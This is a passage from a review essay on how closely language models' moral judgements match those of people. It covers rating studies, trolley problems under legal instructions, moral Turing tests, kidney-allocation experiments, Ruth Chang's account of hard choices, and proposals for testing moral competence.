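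Newer models do better, though how much better again depends on the measure. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 727 Americans on 144 acts, half of them newly written so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-5, from August 2025, had the highest correlation with the human ratings (0.97) and GPT-3.5 the lowest (0.93). Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (0.57), followed by GPT-5 (1.00), GPT-4o-mini (1.37) and GPT-3.5 (1.92). The square roots of these errors show that GPT-5 was typically off by about one point on a nine-point scale, and Qwen by about three-quarters of a point. The average ratings from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average.

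Dillion, Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Qwen did not rate acts significantly too high or too low overall, and suggest that newer models may have less of a problem than the models Grizzard tested. This test can't establish that, because if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, its errors cancel out, as in the example of −3, 0 and 3.

Models also do worse when the material changes. The same researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 to predict average answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. The correlations with the actual averages were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, although Llama had the slightly smaller error. Llama's predictions tracked individuals' answers less closely than national averages. When the researchers gave it a person's age, sex, religion and other details and asked how that person had answered, the correlation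 was only 0.28.

### Changing a few words

The acts in the 2023 study came from published psychology papers, so a model might rate them correctly because their wording was in its training data. To test this, Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the acts and changed a few words, in one case a single letter, so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something else. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded acts, and gave both versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments.

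| Original and reworded act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him / to *shave* him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

People's ratings moved by 2.2 points on average across all 30 acts. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.4, GPT-3.5's by about 0.8, and Llama's and Centaur's by about 1.2. The correlations between models and people fell to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded acts. Centaur's training on human answers made almost no difference. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize to text that looks similar, which does not guarantee that they will respond as people do when the meaning is new.

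Dillion, Liu and colleagues object that many of the new sentences were nonsense. One was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and another described an elderly mosquito trying to catch a lift. It's hard to say what the correct human rating of these would be, even though the survey had warned participants that strange items were not errors. The objection is fair for sentences like these, but the one about campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners was clear, and GPT-4o-mini rated it as almost perfectly moral.

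Dillion, Liu and colleagues offer a better reply with 72 new acts, which they wrote by changing how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person meant to do it. The four models' ratings of these acts correlated with people's at between 0.89 and 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the original acts. This drop is much smaller than the one Schröder and colleagues found. Both studies included GPT-3.5, so the difference can't be due only to better models, and the choice of sentences must account for some of it. Schröder and colleagues' result still matters to anyone using a small, cheap model, since a word like "rightfully" is the sort of detail that decides a real case.

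In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas with added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, which are known to shift people's judgements. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the moral rule at stake, but the kinds of detail that affected them most differed from those that affected people most.

### Trolley problems and legal instructions

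Judges have to apply the law whether or not they agree with it. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane about to be used as a weapon, because German constitutional law forbids the state to weigh lives against one another. A German judge who consulted a language model would need it to apply that principle, whatever moral leanings it had from training.

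In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested whether language models can emulate human normative judgement, using 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas as stand-ins for legal cases. They put each dilemma to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini at least 25 times and recorded how often the model chose to intervene, sacrificing fewer people to save more. The human figures used for comparison came from earlier experiments and from neal.fun, a website with a trolley-problem game.

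People intervened 52 per cent of the time on average, and the models 64 per cent. GPT-3.5 supplied 60 per cent of the models' answers, so the models' average understates how far the newer ones were from people: GPT-4 intervened 79 per cent of the time and o3-mini 76 per cent. The models also disagreed with people about which dilemmas justified intervening. In one, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one and sharing out the organs. GPT-4 consistently chose to intervene, both here and when the case only involved pulling a lever, while o3-mini left the healthy patient alone 72 per cent of the time. The human benchmark is weak, however, because visitors to a game site are not a representative sample of any country, and some may have pulled the lever to see what would happen.

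The researchers then repeated the experiment, giving the model one of three instructions. The deontological instruction described human dignity as an absolute principle that no number of lives could outweigh. The utilitarian instruction was to save as many lives as possible, and the third was to balance the two concerns.

| Instruction | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened | GPT-3.5 refused to decide |
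|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 24% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% | 5% |

GPT-4's answers mostly stayed the same when it was told that dignity was absolute. The researchers found that o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, followed this instruction far more closely but hardly reacted when told to balance dignity against the number of lives saved. They count this as a failure, though the balancing instruction may be partly to blame. The model was told that dignity was not absolute and that the number of lives saved was relevant, but not how much weight to give dignity. A conscientious human adviser could follow that instruction and still intervene in most of the 41 cases.

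Following the law is also a different goal from matching public judgement. When o3-mini followed the deontological instruction, it intervened far less often than people did. A German court might accept that, but the model matched people less closely than it did with no instruction.

Engel and colleagues also asked the models to predict what people would choose. The models predicted more utilitarian choices than people actually made, and their own choices were more utilitarian still. Wrong predictions about people therefore explain part of the gap between the models' choices and people's, but accurate predictions would not have closed it completely.

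The three OpenAI models are now old, and the published version of the study adds four from other companies. The economist Alvin Roth reproduces its abstract in a blog post, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to instructions. A court choosing among these models would have to decide whether matching the public or following instructions mattered more.

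Other studies give reason to doubt that language models are utilitarian in general. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier research. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas and deontological answers to others. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that two early GPT-3.5 models were no more utilitarian than people. One was less utilitarian than people in "personal" dilemmas, where the person deciding has to do the harm directly, for example by pushing someone off a bridge.

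### Doing nothing and saying no

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and the researchers asked them both to give advice and to answer as if they were participants. The models were more altruistic than people when a dilemma set individual interests against the group's. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

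Differences between the dilemmas probably explain much of the contrast with GPT-4's tendency to favour pulling the lever. In a typical trolley problem, acting saves the most people, so a model that only counts lives will appear biased toward action. In other dilemmas, doing nothing can save more people. A researcher who used only one kind of dilemma might describe the same model as ruthlessly calculating or as excessively cautious, depending on which kind they chose.

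A second study, with 490 participants, confirmed the omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also report that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rephrasing a question could change what the models recommended. For example, a model with this bias might say no when someone asks whether to report a colleague for fiddling expenses, then say no again when asked whether to keep quiet about it, which amounts to recommending the report. In a further test with more natural situations, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still had both biases and people had neither.

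The first of these may not be a bias. Many deontologists believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and might think the models were right to favour inaction more than people do. The second is harder to defend, because no major moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question was "should I report it?" or "should I keep quiet?".

### A war crimes appeal

The human answers in these studies come mainly from members of the public. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) instead compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges, using a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to the judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent.

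GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. The judges were more easily swayed than GPT-4o by legally irrelevant factors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight can have seen each one.

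GPT-4o emulated these judges badly, but that doesn't show that its decisions were worse. If sympathy should play no part in an appeal, GPT-4o did what judges are supposed to do and the human judges did not. The Law School's article raises the opposite possibility, that the judges were wiser than the rules they were meant to apply. The experiment can't settle this, because it measures what influences decisions, and people disagree about what should influence them. Any mismatch between a model and people in this area of research is evidence of an error by the model only if there is some reason to trust the people's judgement.

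### Moral Turing tests

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its typed answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its moral judgements from human ones.

This is a different standard from matching verdicts, and a system can meet either without the other. A model that always gave the kidney to Patient B would pass the test if nobody could tell its prose from a doctor's, even if most people would choose Patient A. A model might also fail despite agreeing with people in every case, because its lack of typing mistakes revealed that it wasn't human.

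In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the Moral Turing Test with 299 American adults and GPT-4. Participants read ten pairs of explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by a university student and the other by GPT-4. Before they knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than the students'. They could generally identify the machine's explanations when asked to. GPT-4 therefore failed the test as Allen and his co-authors had framed it, possibly because its answers were noticeably better than the students'.

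Garcia and colleagues studied how people's agreement with an answer and their guesses about whether an AI wrote it affect each other. They collected answers to 60 scenarios, some moral and some not, from 30 people and the early GPT-3.5 models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each answer was a yes or no with written reasons. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

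Readers correctly told model answers from human ones 64 per cent of the time for text-davinci-002 and 71 per cent for text-davinci-003, against 50 per cent by chance. The more advanced model was easier to detect, apparently because its answers were long-winded and tended to repeat the question ("it is not appropriate to..."). Readers also took typing errors and the word "I" as signs of a human. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten text-davinci-002's answers and add mistakes, detection in personal moral dilemmas fell below 60 per cent. Detection scores evidently depend a lot on presentation and may rise or fall without any change in the moral judgements.

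Readers agreed less often with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Yet in the personal dilemmas they agreed more with text-davinci-003's answers than with the human ones. People seem to have liked some of the machine's answers and attributed them to humans. They may instead have inferred that a person wrote an answer because they agreed with it, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The study came out in August 2026, but its models predate ChatGPT, so detection rates may be quite different for current models.

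### What readers' preferences can show

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Participants often recognized the AI's writing, so GPT-4o would have failed an ordinary Turing test, but the researchers say it passed a "comparative" one, which measures how a machine's answers rate beside a person's. Scientific American describes another comparison, in which people found GPT-4's advice neither more nor less valuable than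 Appiah's.

These results suggest that many people would be happy with a model's advice, but they are much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because readers rate the verdict and the writing together. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that style also explains the preference for GPT-4 in their study. Garcia and colleagues offer some support for this. After they made text-davinci-002's answers less polished, readers no longer leaned towards the AI in personal dilemmas, although length and typing errors did not by themselves predict whether a reader agreed.

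Developers also train language models to give answers that raters prefer, so it would be surprising if a model did badly with the readers in these experiments. A model that readers rate highly may well have good moral judgement, but the ratings are weaker evidence of it than they would be without that training.

High ratings also don't show that a judgement is correct. A good writer could make a thoughtful, sympathetic case for giving the kidney to A and an equally good one for giving it to B. Readers might rate both above a doctor's two-line answer, even though the two verdicts can't both be right. The readers in these studies had no answer key, so when they rated advice as "morally correct", they were comparing it with their own opinions. Advice that corrected a common moral mistake could easily have scored worse than advice that repeated it.

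High ratings don't show that a model's judgement is human-like either. If readers consistently prefer the model's answers to people's, the two sets of answers must differ in a way that readers notice, and that difference counts against emulation even if the model's answers are better.

Some failures also can't be detected by reading one answer at a time. A model that tends to say "no" can advise against reporting the colleague when asked about reporting, and against keeping quiet when asked about keeping quiet, with a sensible and well-written reason each time. Two readers who each saw one of these answers might both give it top marks, unaware that the model had contradicted itself.

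## Disagreement, indecision and hard choices

Most of the comparisons so far score a system against the average or majority answer. But a majority answer alone doesn't show whether 51 people in 100 chose it or 95. Suppose again that 60 people in 100 would give the kidney to Patient A. If a hospital puts a thousand similar pairs to a system that matches the majority, the system will favour the patient like A every time, and the views of the other 40 per cent will never affect the result.

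The usual way of scoring predictions, by accuracy, encourages systems to leave out minority views. Suppose 60 per cent of a population answers A and 40 per cent answers B. A system that has to guess the answer of one person picked at random will be right 60 per cent of the time if it always guesses A. If it guesses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, it matches the spread of opinion but is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore choose the system that always guesses A.

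A 60–40 split can also come from different states of mind. People may disagree, with 60 sure of A and 40 sure of B, in which case they probably need a vote or a compromise. They may each be in doubt and lean only slightly one way, in which case more time or information could help, as some participants in the kidney interviews thought it would. Or they may face what philosophers call a hard choice, where they know the facts, have thought them through, and find that neither patient has the stronger claim, although the claims are not exactly equal either. More information won't help with a hard choice.

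### Fourteen kidney choices and a coin

The kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues tested language models on disagreement and indecision. Across its 14 choices between patients, about 17 per cent of people's answers went to the less popular patient. For each model, the equivalent figure was the share of answers that departed from its own usual choice, which was 6 per cent at most. This figure shows how consistently a model answered, not whether it agreed with people. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose answers varied most, fairly consistently preferred patients with fewer dependants, which most people did not.

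The models' consistent choices also differed most from people's when people were divided. The models agreed with people on pairs of patients where more than 90 per cent of people made the same choice, but on several controversial pairs most models consistently picked the patient that most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

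Dickerson and colleagues then offered a third option, flipping a coin. People used it at broadly similar rates across the choices, while most models hardly used it. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose the coin almost every time when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. They also produced gibberish at that setting, so these choices are little evidence of moral doubt.

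The human coin flips are also hard to interpret. A person who firmly believes that the two patients have an equal claim will flip a coin out of conviction. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may also flip to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Both explanations fit the even rate of coin flips across choices better than doubt does, since doubt should increase when the patients are closely matched.

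Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, partly corrected this. The researchers had 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They trained four open models on the first 30 from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. When people could choose a coin flip, the best model's accuracy rose from 45 per cent to 66 per cent. None of the four models had chosen the coin before fine-tuning, and afterwards they did so fairly often. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the flips that people made.

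This result may be less bad than it sounds, because the input described the two patients but not the person whose decision the model was predicting. Suppose 30 per cent of people flip a coin over every pair. A model that flips 30 per cent of the time would match the population's rate exactly, yet 70 per cent of its flips would land on people who made a choice, and it would miss 70 per cent of the real flips. Fine-tuning clearly made the models express more indecision, but these scores give much less evidence of whether they express it in the right cases.

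### One model against many people

The gap of 17 per cent to 6 per cent is between one respondent asked 60 times and many respondents asked once, so it does not show that models are more rigid than a person. When Boerstler and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly, individuals often reversed their answers on controversial pairs but hardly ever on easy ones. The 14 choices include both kinds, so one person answering them repeatedly might not vary much more than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

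Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether models could adopt one person's outlook by showing them 20 of that person's decisions and asking them to predict the other 20. The examples barely helped. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58 to 64. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82 per cent. People's disagreements therefore seem to be fairly systematic, since 20 answers reveal a good deal about what someone cares about. When the coin was an option, networks trained on one person's answers correctly predicted 76 per cent of decisions, against 67 per cent for a network trained on everyone's. The two tests used slightly different sets of decisions, but the result suggests that whether someone hesitates over a decision depends partly on the person.

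### The values models appeal to

People can also disagree about why an act is wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts and reasons of people and language models on 1,618 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. To reduce the chance that models would rely on memorized replies, the researchers had a language model reword the posts and dropped any that it still recognized as coming from the forum. Ten models then judged each conflict as many times as people had, 32 times on average.

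The OpenAI models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by about 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small where nearly everyone agreed and reached about 34 points where people were most divided. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, and a wise and decisive human judge would show the same pattern. An adviser who always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points out when 95 per cent of people agree and 45 points out when 55 per cent do.

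Russo and colleagues sorted the values that models and people mentioned when explaining their judgements into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 82 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35 per cent. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. The difference in variety was greatest on the conflicts that divided people most. Individuals also favour certain values, so some of the difference comes from comparing a few models with thousands of commenters. Still, someone who can't see the other side of a family row may get less help from a model than from a handful of strangers.

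To widen the range of values, the researchers devised a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each answer, a program randomly draws a few values, weighted by how often people mention them when discussing the topic, and the prompt tells the model to judge the case by those values. This cut the average difference in verdicts from 22 points (the best result without the method) to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided conflicts. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51 per cent. However, the frequencies came from explanations in the same dataset that the researchers used for scoring, which gave the method an advantage. A stricter test would take the values from one set of conflicts and score the verdicts on another.

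### Should an adviser mirror a population?

Dynamic Moral Profiling produces a realistic mix of values over many answers, but as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, a user often sees only one answer. Someone who asks whether to move a parent into care might get an answer based on family duty, while a neighbour in the same position gets one based on autonomy. Neither would know that a program had picked the value behind their answer at random.

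Giving each answer as often as people in the population do is right for simulating an opinion survey, but it seems a bad way to advise anyone. A system that did this might choose A this morning and B this afternoon with no difference between the cases. The advice patients get already depends on which doctor they see, and a system with a single view would replace many doctors' views with one. But each doctor can explain their own view and will apply it to the next patient. Mirroring the population would also reproduce its prejudices. If 5 per cent of people would refuse a kidney to anyone homeless, a faithful copy would recommend refusal in one answer out of 20.

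Reporting the spread of opinion is better. Dickerson and colleagues advise showing several plausible recommendations and how common each one is, and Russo and colleagues suggest combining several moral perspectives in a single reply. A doctor would then learn that four people in ten favour B, and why. But the developer has to decide whose opinions to count, and needs real data on them. The doctor still has to choose, and may reasonably want to know what the adviser would do.

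An adviser can emulate the judgement of a thoughtful individual and also tell the listener what other people think. A sensible colleague will often say, "I'd give it to A, but plenty of people here would disagree, mainly because of the children." This seems the right aim for a system that gives advice. A system that makes the decision itself raises further questions about legitimacy, which are discussed later.

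### Understanding a disagreement

The Deliberative Reason Index is meant to measure whether people understand why they disagree, which percentages don't reveal. Political scientists developed it for citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) explains that participants rate a few dozen statements about the issue and then rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between the two people's ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

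If two people's ratings correlate at −0.7 and their rankings do too, they disagree strongly, but the gap is zero and they score a perfect 1 because their different choices reflect their different reasons. If their ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the score is −0.2. They share most of their reasons but make different choices, which suggests that one of them hasn't connected their reasons to their choices.

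*Triage against the Machine*, a project description from ZDA, a Swiss centre for research on democracy, proposes using the index to test whether language models can emulate this sort of reasoning, and predicts that they will struggle. It gives no results, but Flechtner reports some from other work with the same index. Kreia Umbelino and Veri tested 54 models by comparing each one's answers with those of assembly members who had discussed the same issue, 526 people in all. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34, although more than half the models did about as well as people. A low score here means that a model connected reasons to policies differently from the participants, though its own answers may still have been coherent.

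*Can LLMs deliberate?* also reports a second experiment, in which models held the discussions themselves. It ran 1,980 sessions with groups of five, using models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 topics from real assemblies. In the sessions that included a discussion, the models were about as respectful and as good at justifying their claims as people, scoring 2.94 out of 4 compared with 2.98 for people. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. The index fell on ethically contested topics, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

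The groups also started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, partly because most consisted of five copies of one model at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all random variation. Groups that mixed models from different companies were still only about half as diverse as human ones. In a small follow-up of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models value profiles based on real participants' survey answers. This made the groups more diverse than human ones, but the index did not improve. The models with profiles moved closer together on the considerations and barely changed their policy rankings, whereas people in the real assemblies had mostly moved closer together on which policies they preferred. If this holds up in larger studies, giving models different opinions is not enough to make them work through a disagreement as people do.

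### Ruth Chang on hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices stay hard even when one person has all the facts and nobody else is involved. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers cases where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Her argument that such options need not be equal can be put in terms of the two patients:

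1. Neither patient has a stronger claim to the kidney than the other.
2. A test then shows that A would live a month longer with the kidney than the doctors thought, which makes A's claim slightly stronger than it was.
3. Even so, A's claim is not stronger than B's.

If the claims had been exactly equal at the start, anything that strengthened A's claim would have put A ahead. Strengthening A's claim did not put A ahead, so the claims were not equal. Since neither was stronger, none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) holds between them.

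A sceptic can reply that one patient did have the better claim and we couldn't tell. Chang answers with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet. You can find that neither tastes better to you, add whipped cream to the pie, and still find that neither tastes better. You are the authority on what tastes good to you, so ignorance is unlikely to be the explanation. The argument is weaker in the kidney case, where nobody has such authority, though Chang thinks we can sometimes be certain enough for practical purposes.

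Chang next claims that the options are still comparable and are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* contrasts this with Joseph Raz's view that such options are incomparable and that reason cannot guide the choice between them. To show that options A and B are comparable, Chang starts with something clearly worse than B and improves it in small steps until it is as good as A. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this probably repeats an ancient puzzle, in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. If "comparable" is precise and the puzzle doesn't arise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or fails to persuade anyone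 who doubts it.

Chang argues that someone should choose between options on a par by making a commitment. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives the example of someone torn between accountancy and music. By deciding to be a person who puts art before financial security, they create a new reason to choose music.

Many decision systems give each option a score. For any two options, one score must be higher or the two must be equal, so these systems cannot represent parity. With the invented weights from the earlier Bradley–Terry example, if one of two tied patients turns out to be a year younger, that patient's chance of being preferred rises from 50 to 50.7 per cent. A system that picks the higher score will then pick that patient every time. Goodman concludes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that there are choices AI cannot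 and should not resolve.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer put it to Chang that the damage would be limited, since either option is acceptable when two are on a par. She compared such a system to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be fine, but the child ends up living the parents' version of their life. The comparison is persuasive for careers but less so for kidneys, because the hospital isn't choosing how to live its own life, and a patient who loses out can fairly ask why somebody else's commitment should decide the matter.

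Chang's view also affects how to read the coin experiment. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that tossing a coin can be an acceptable response to uncertainty or incomparability, but that parity between two options never justifies it. If that's right, someone who saw the kidney decision as a hard choice had a reason not to use the coin, and a model's failure to use it shows nothing about whether the model can recognize a hard choice.

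### Detecting hard choices and handing them back

Language models complicate the argument because, as Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, they can discuss several objectives and describe a choice as hard. Wang also criticizes Chang and Goodman for not saying which kind of AI they mean. A model can write "neither patient has the stronger claim", but this matters only if it does so in the right cases. Chang's argument suggests a test in which a researcher collects pairs of options that a model describes as undecided, slightly improves one option in each pair, and asks again. If the model now always prefers the improved option, it was probably treating the pairs as ties rather than hard choices.

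Wang does agree with Chang about AI agents designed to find the best option. Such a system could avoid a single score by listing every option that no other option beats on all counts, which engineers call the Pareto front, but the list wouldn't separate hard choices from easy ones. It would include both a patient who would gain 30 years and has one dependant and a patient who would gain a week and has two, though few people would hesitate between them.

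Chang proposes designing machines to recognize hard choices and pass them to a person, rather than banning machines from making decisions. Wang suggests that an ensemble, meaning several models consulted together, might detect these choices. In a simple version, the models would weigh the considerations differently, and the system would flag any case on which they disagreed. But they might also disagree because information is missing, or because they learned from people who disagree. The person receiving the case would need to know the cause, since a missing test result can be requested, but a hard choice does not call for more information.

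Handing cases back to people also takes time and staff. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values conflict and there is no correct way to weigh them, a system has to use a hidden weighting, break ties arbitrarily or defer to people. It also argues that deferring on every decision doesn't scale. A self-driving car choosing its path many times a second can't consult anyone. Wang considers letting AI agents settle hard choices themselves by changing their own objectives, but doubts that they have the necessary autonomy and finds it unclear whether people should want them to do this.

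For organ allocation, a more practical option is to let people choose the rule. Wang describes a study of liver allocation in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each. They discarded policies that were worse than another on every measure and left the choice among the rest to transplant policymakers. The policymakers must decide how many extra deaths, if any, to accept in exchange for fairer access, but they decide this once, and a computer can then rank the patients whenever a liver arrives. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly applies Chang's idea to the people with a stake in a system, rather than to a single chooser. They may well disagree, and would then need a fair way to settle the matter as well as a willingness to commit.

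## Whether models judge for moral reasons

Suppose a language model recommends giving a donor kidney to Patient A and explains that A is expected to gain more years of life. Many doctors would give the same explanation. But the model could have written the same answer even if it had picked A for another reason, such as a tendency to favour whichever patient is listed first, because recommendations in its training data usually come with a respectable justification.

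### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, based *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) on the distinction between moral performance (acceptable outputs) and moral competence (acceptable outputs for the right reasons). Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that "you can perform well but not understand."

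The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a system on every case it will meet. A model that does well on 500 test cases by responding to the right considerations will probably do well on the next one too, but a model that does well by matching patterns may fail when the pattern doesn't hold. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. UAB Reporter gives organ allocation as an example of a job where one would want that evidence before using a system.

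Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence. They call the first the *facsimile problem*. A model's training data contains the moral tests that experts have written for people, along with commentary on the answers, so a good analysis of the trolley problem may reproduce somebody else's. They propose writing new questions that a model would get wrong if it relied on resemblance. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relies on the vocabulary might treat the case as incest. They also want researchers to repeat each question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

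Another difficulty is *moral multidimensionality*, meaning that a judgement depends on many considerations that interact with one another and with the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying the details of one scenario, including some that are morally relevant and some that are not. In the kidney case, a tester might change A's prognosis in one version and A's name in another. A competent model could change its verdict because of the new prognosis but should not do so because of the new name.

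The remaining difficulty is pluralism. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures and between areas of life, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes it as a feature of the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one. The two problems are connected because a model with users all over the world has some reason to adapt to local norms, but an adaptable model is hard to tell apart from one that has no view and goes along with whoever is asking. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve the problem of pluralism, and the researchers suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

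May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The paper's main criticism, however, is that the right tests don't exist yet. That is a better reason to suspend judgement about current models than to conclude that they aren't competent. The proposed tests also all concern behaviour, so they leave open whether moral judgement requires feeling.

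### What 69 evaluations measured

Most existing research was not designed to detect competence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of paid online workers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

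None of the 69 checked whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict. A researcher could check by removing the stated reason and asking again. For example, if a model justifies choosing patient A on the grounds that A would live longer, the researcher can tell it that both patients have the same life expectancy. If the model still chooses A, and now cites A's lack of dependants as a practical advantage, it was probably not relying on life expectancy in the first place.

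Snoswell and colleagues are even more critical of the cases. More than half of the papers used artificial dilemmas, and only 14 used real cases. Nearly all gave the model a short text in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which the survey compares to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. The kidney vignette has the same fault. It states each patient's age, drinking and dependants, so the reader knows what to consider. A real patient's file might run to hundreds of pages, and the most important fact in it could be a nurse's remark that the willing donor seems frightened of the patient. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

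Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information before judging. People often can, and some participants in the kidney interviews did.

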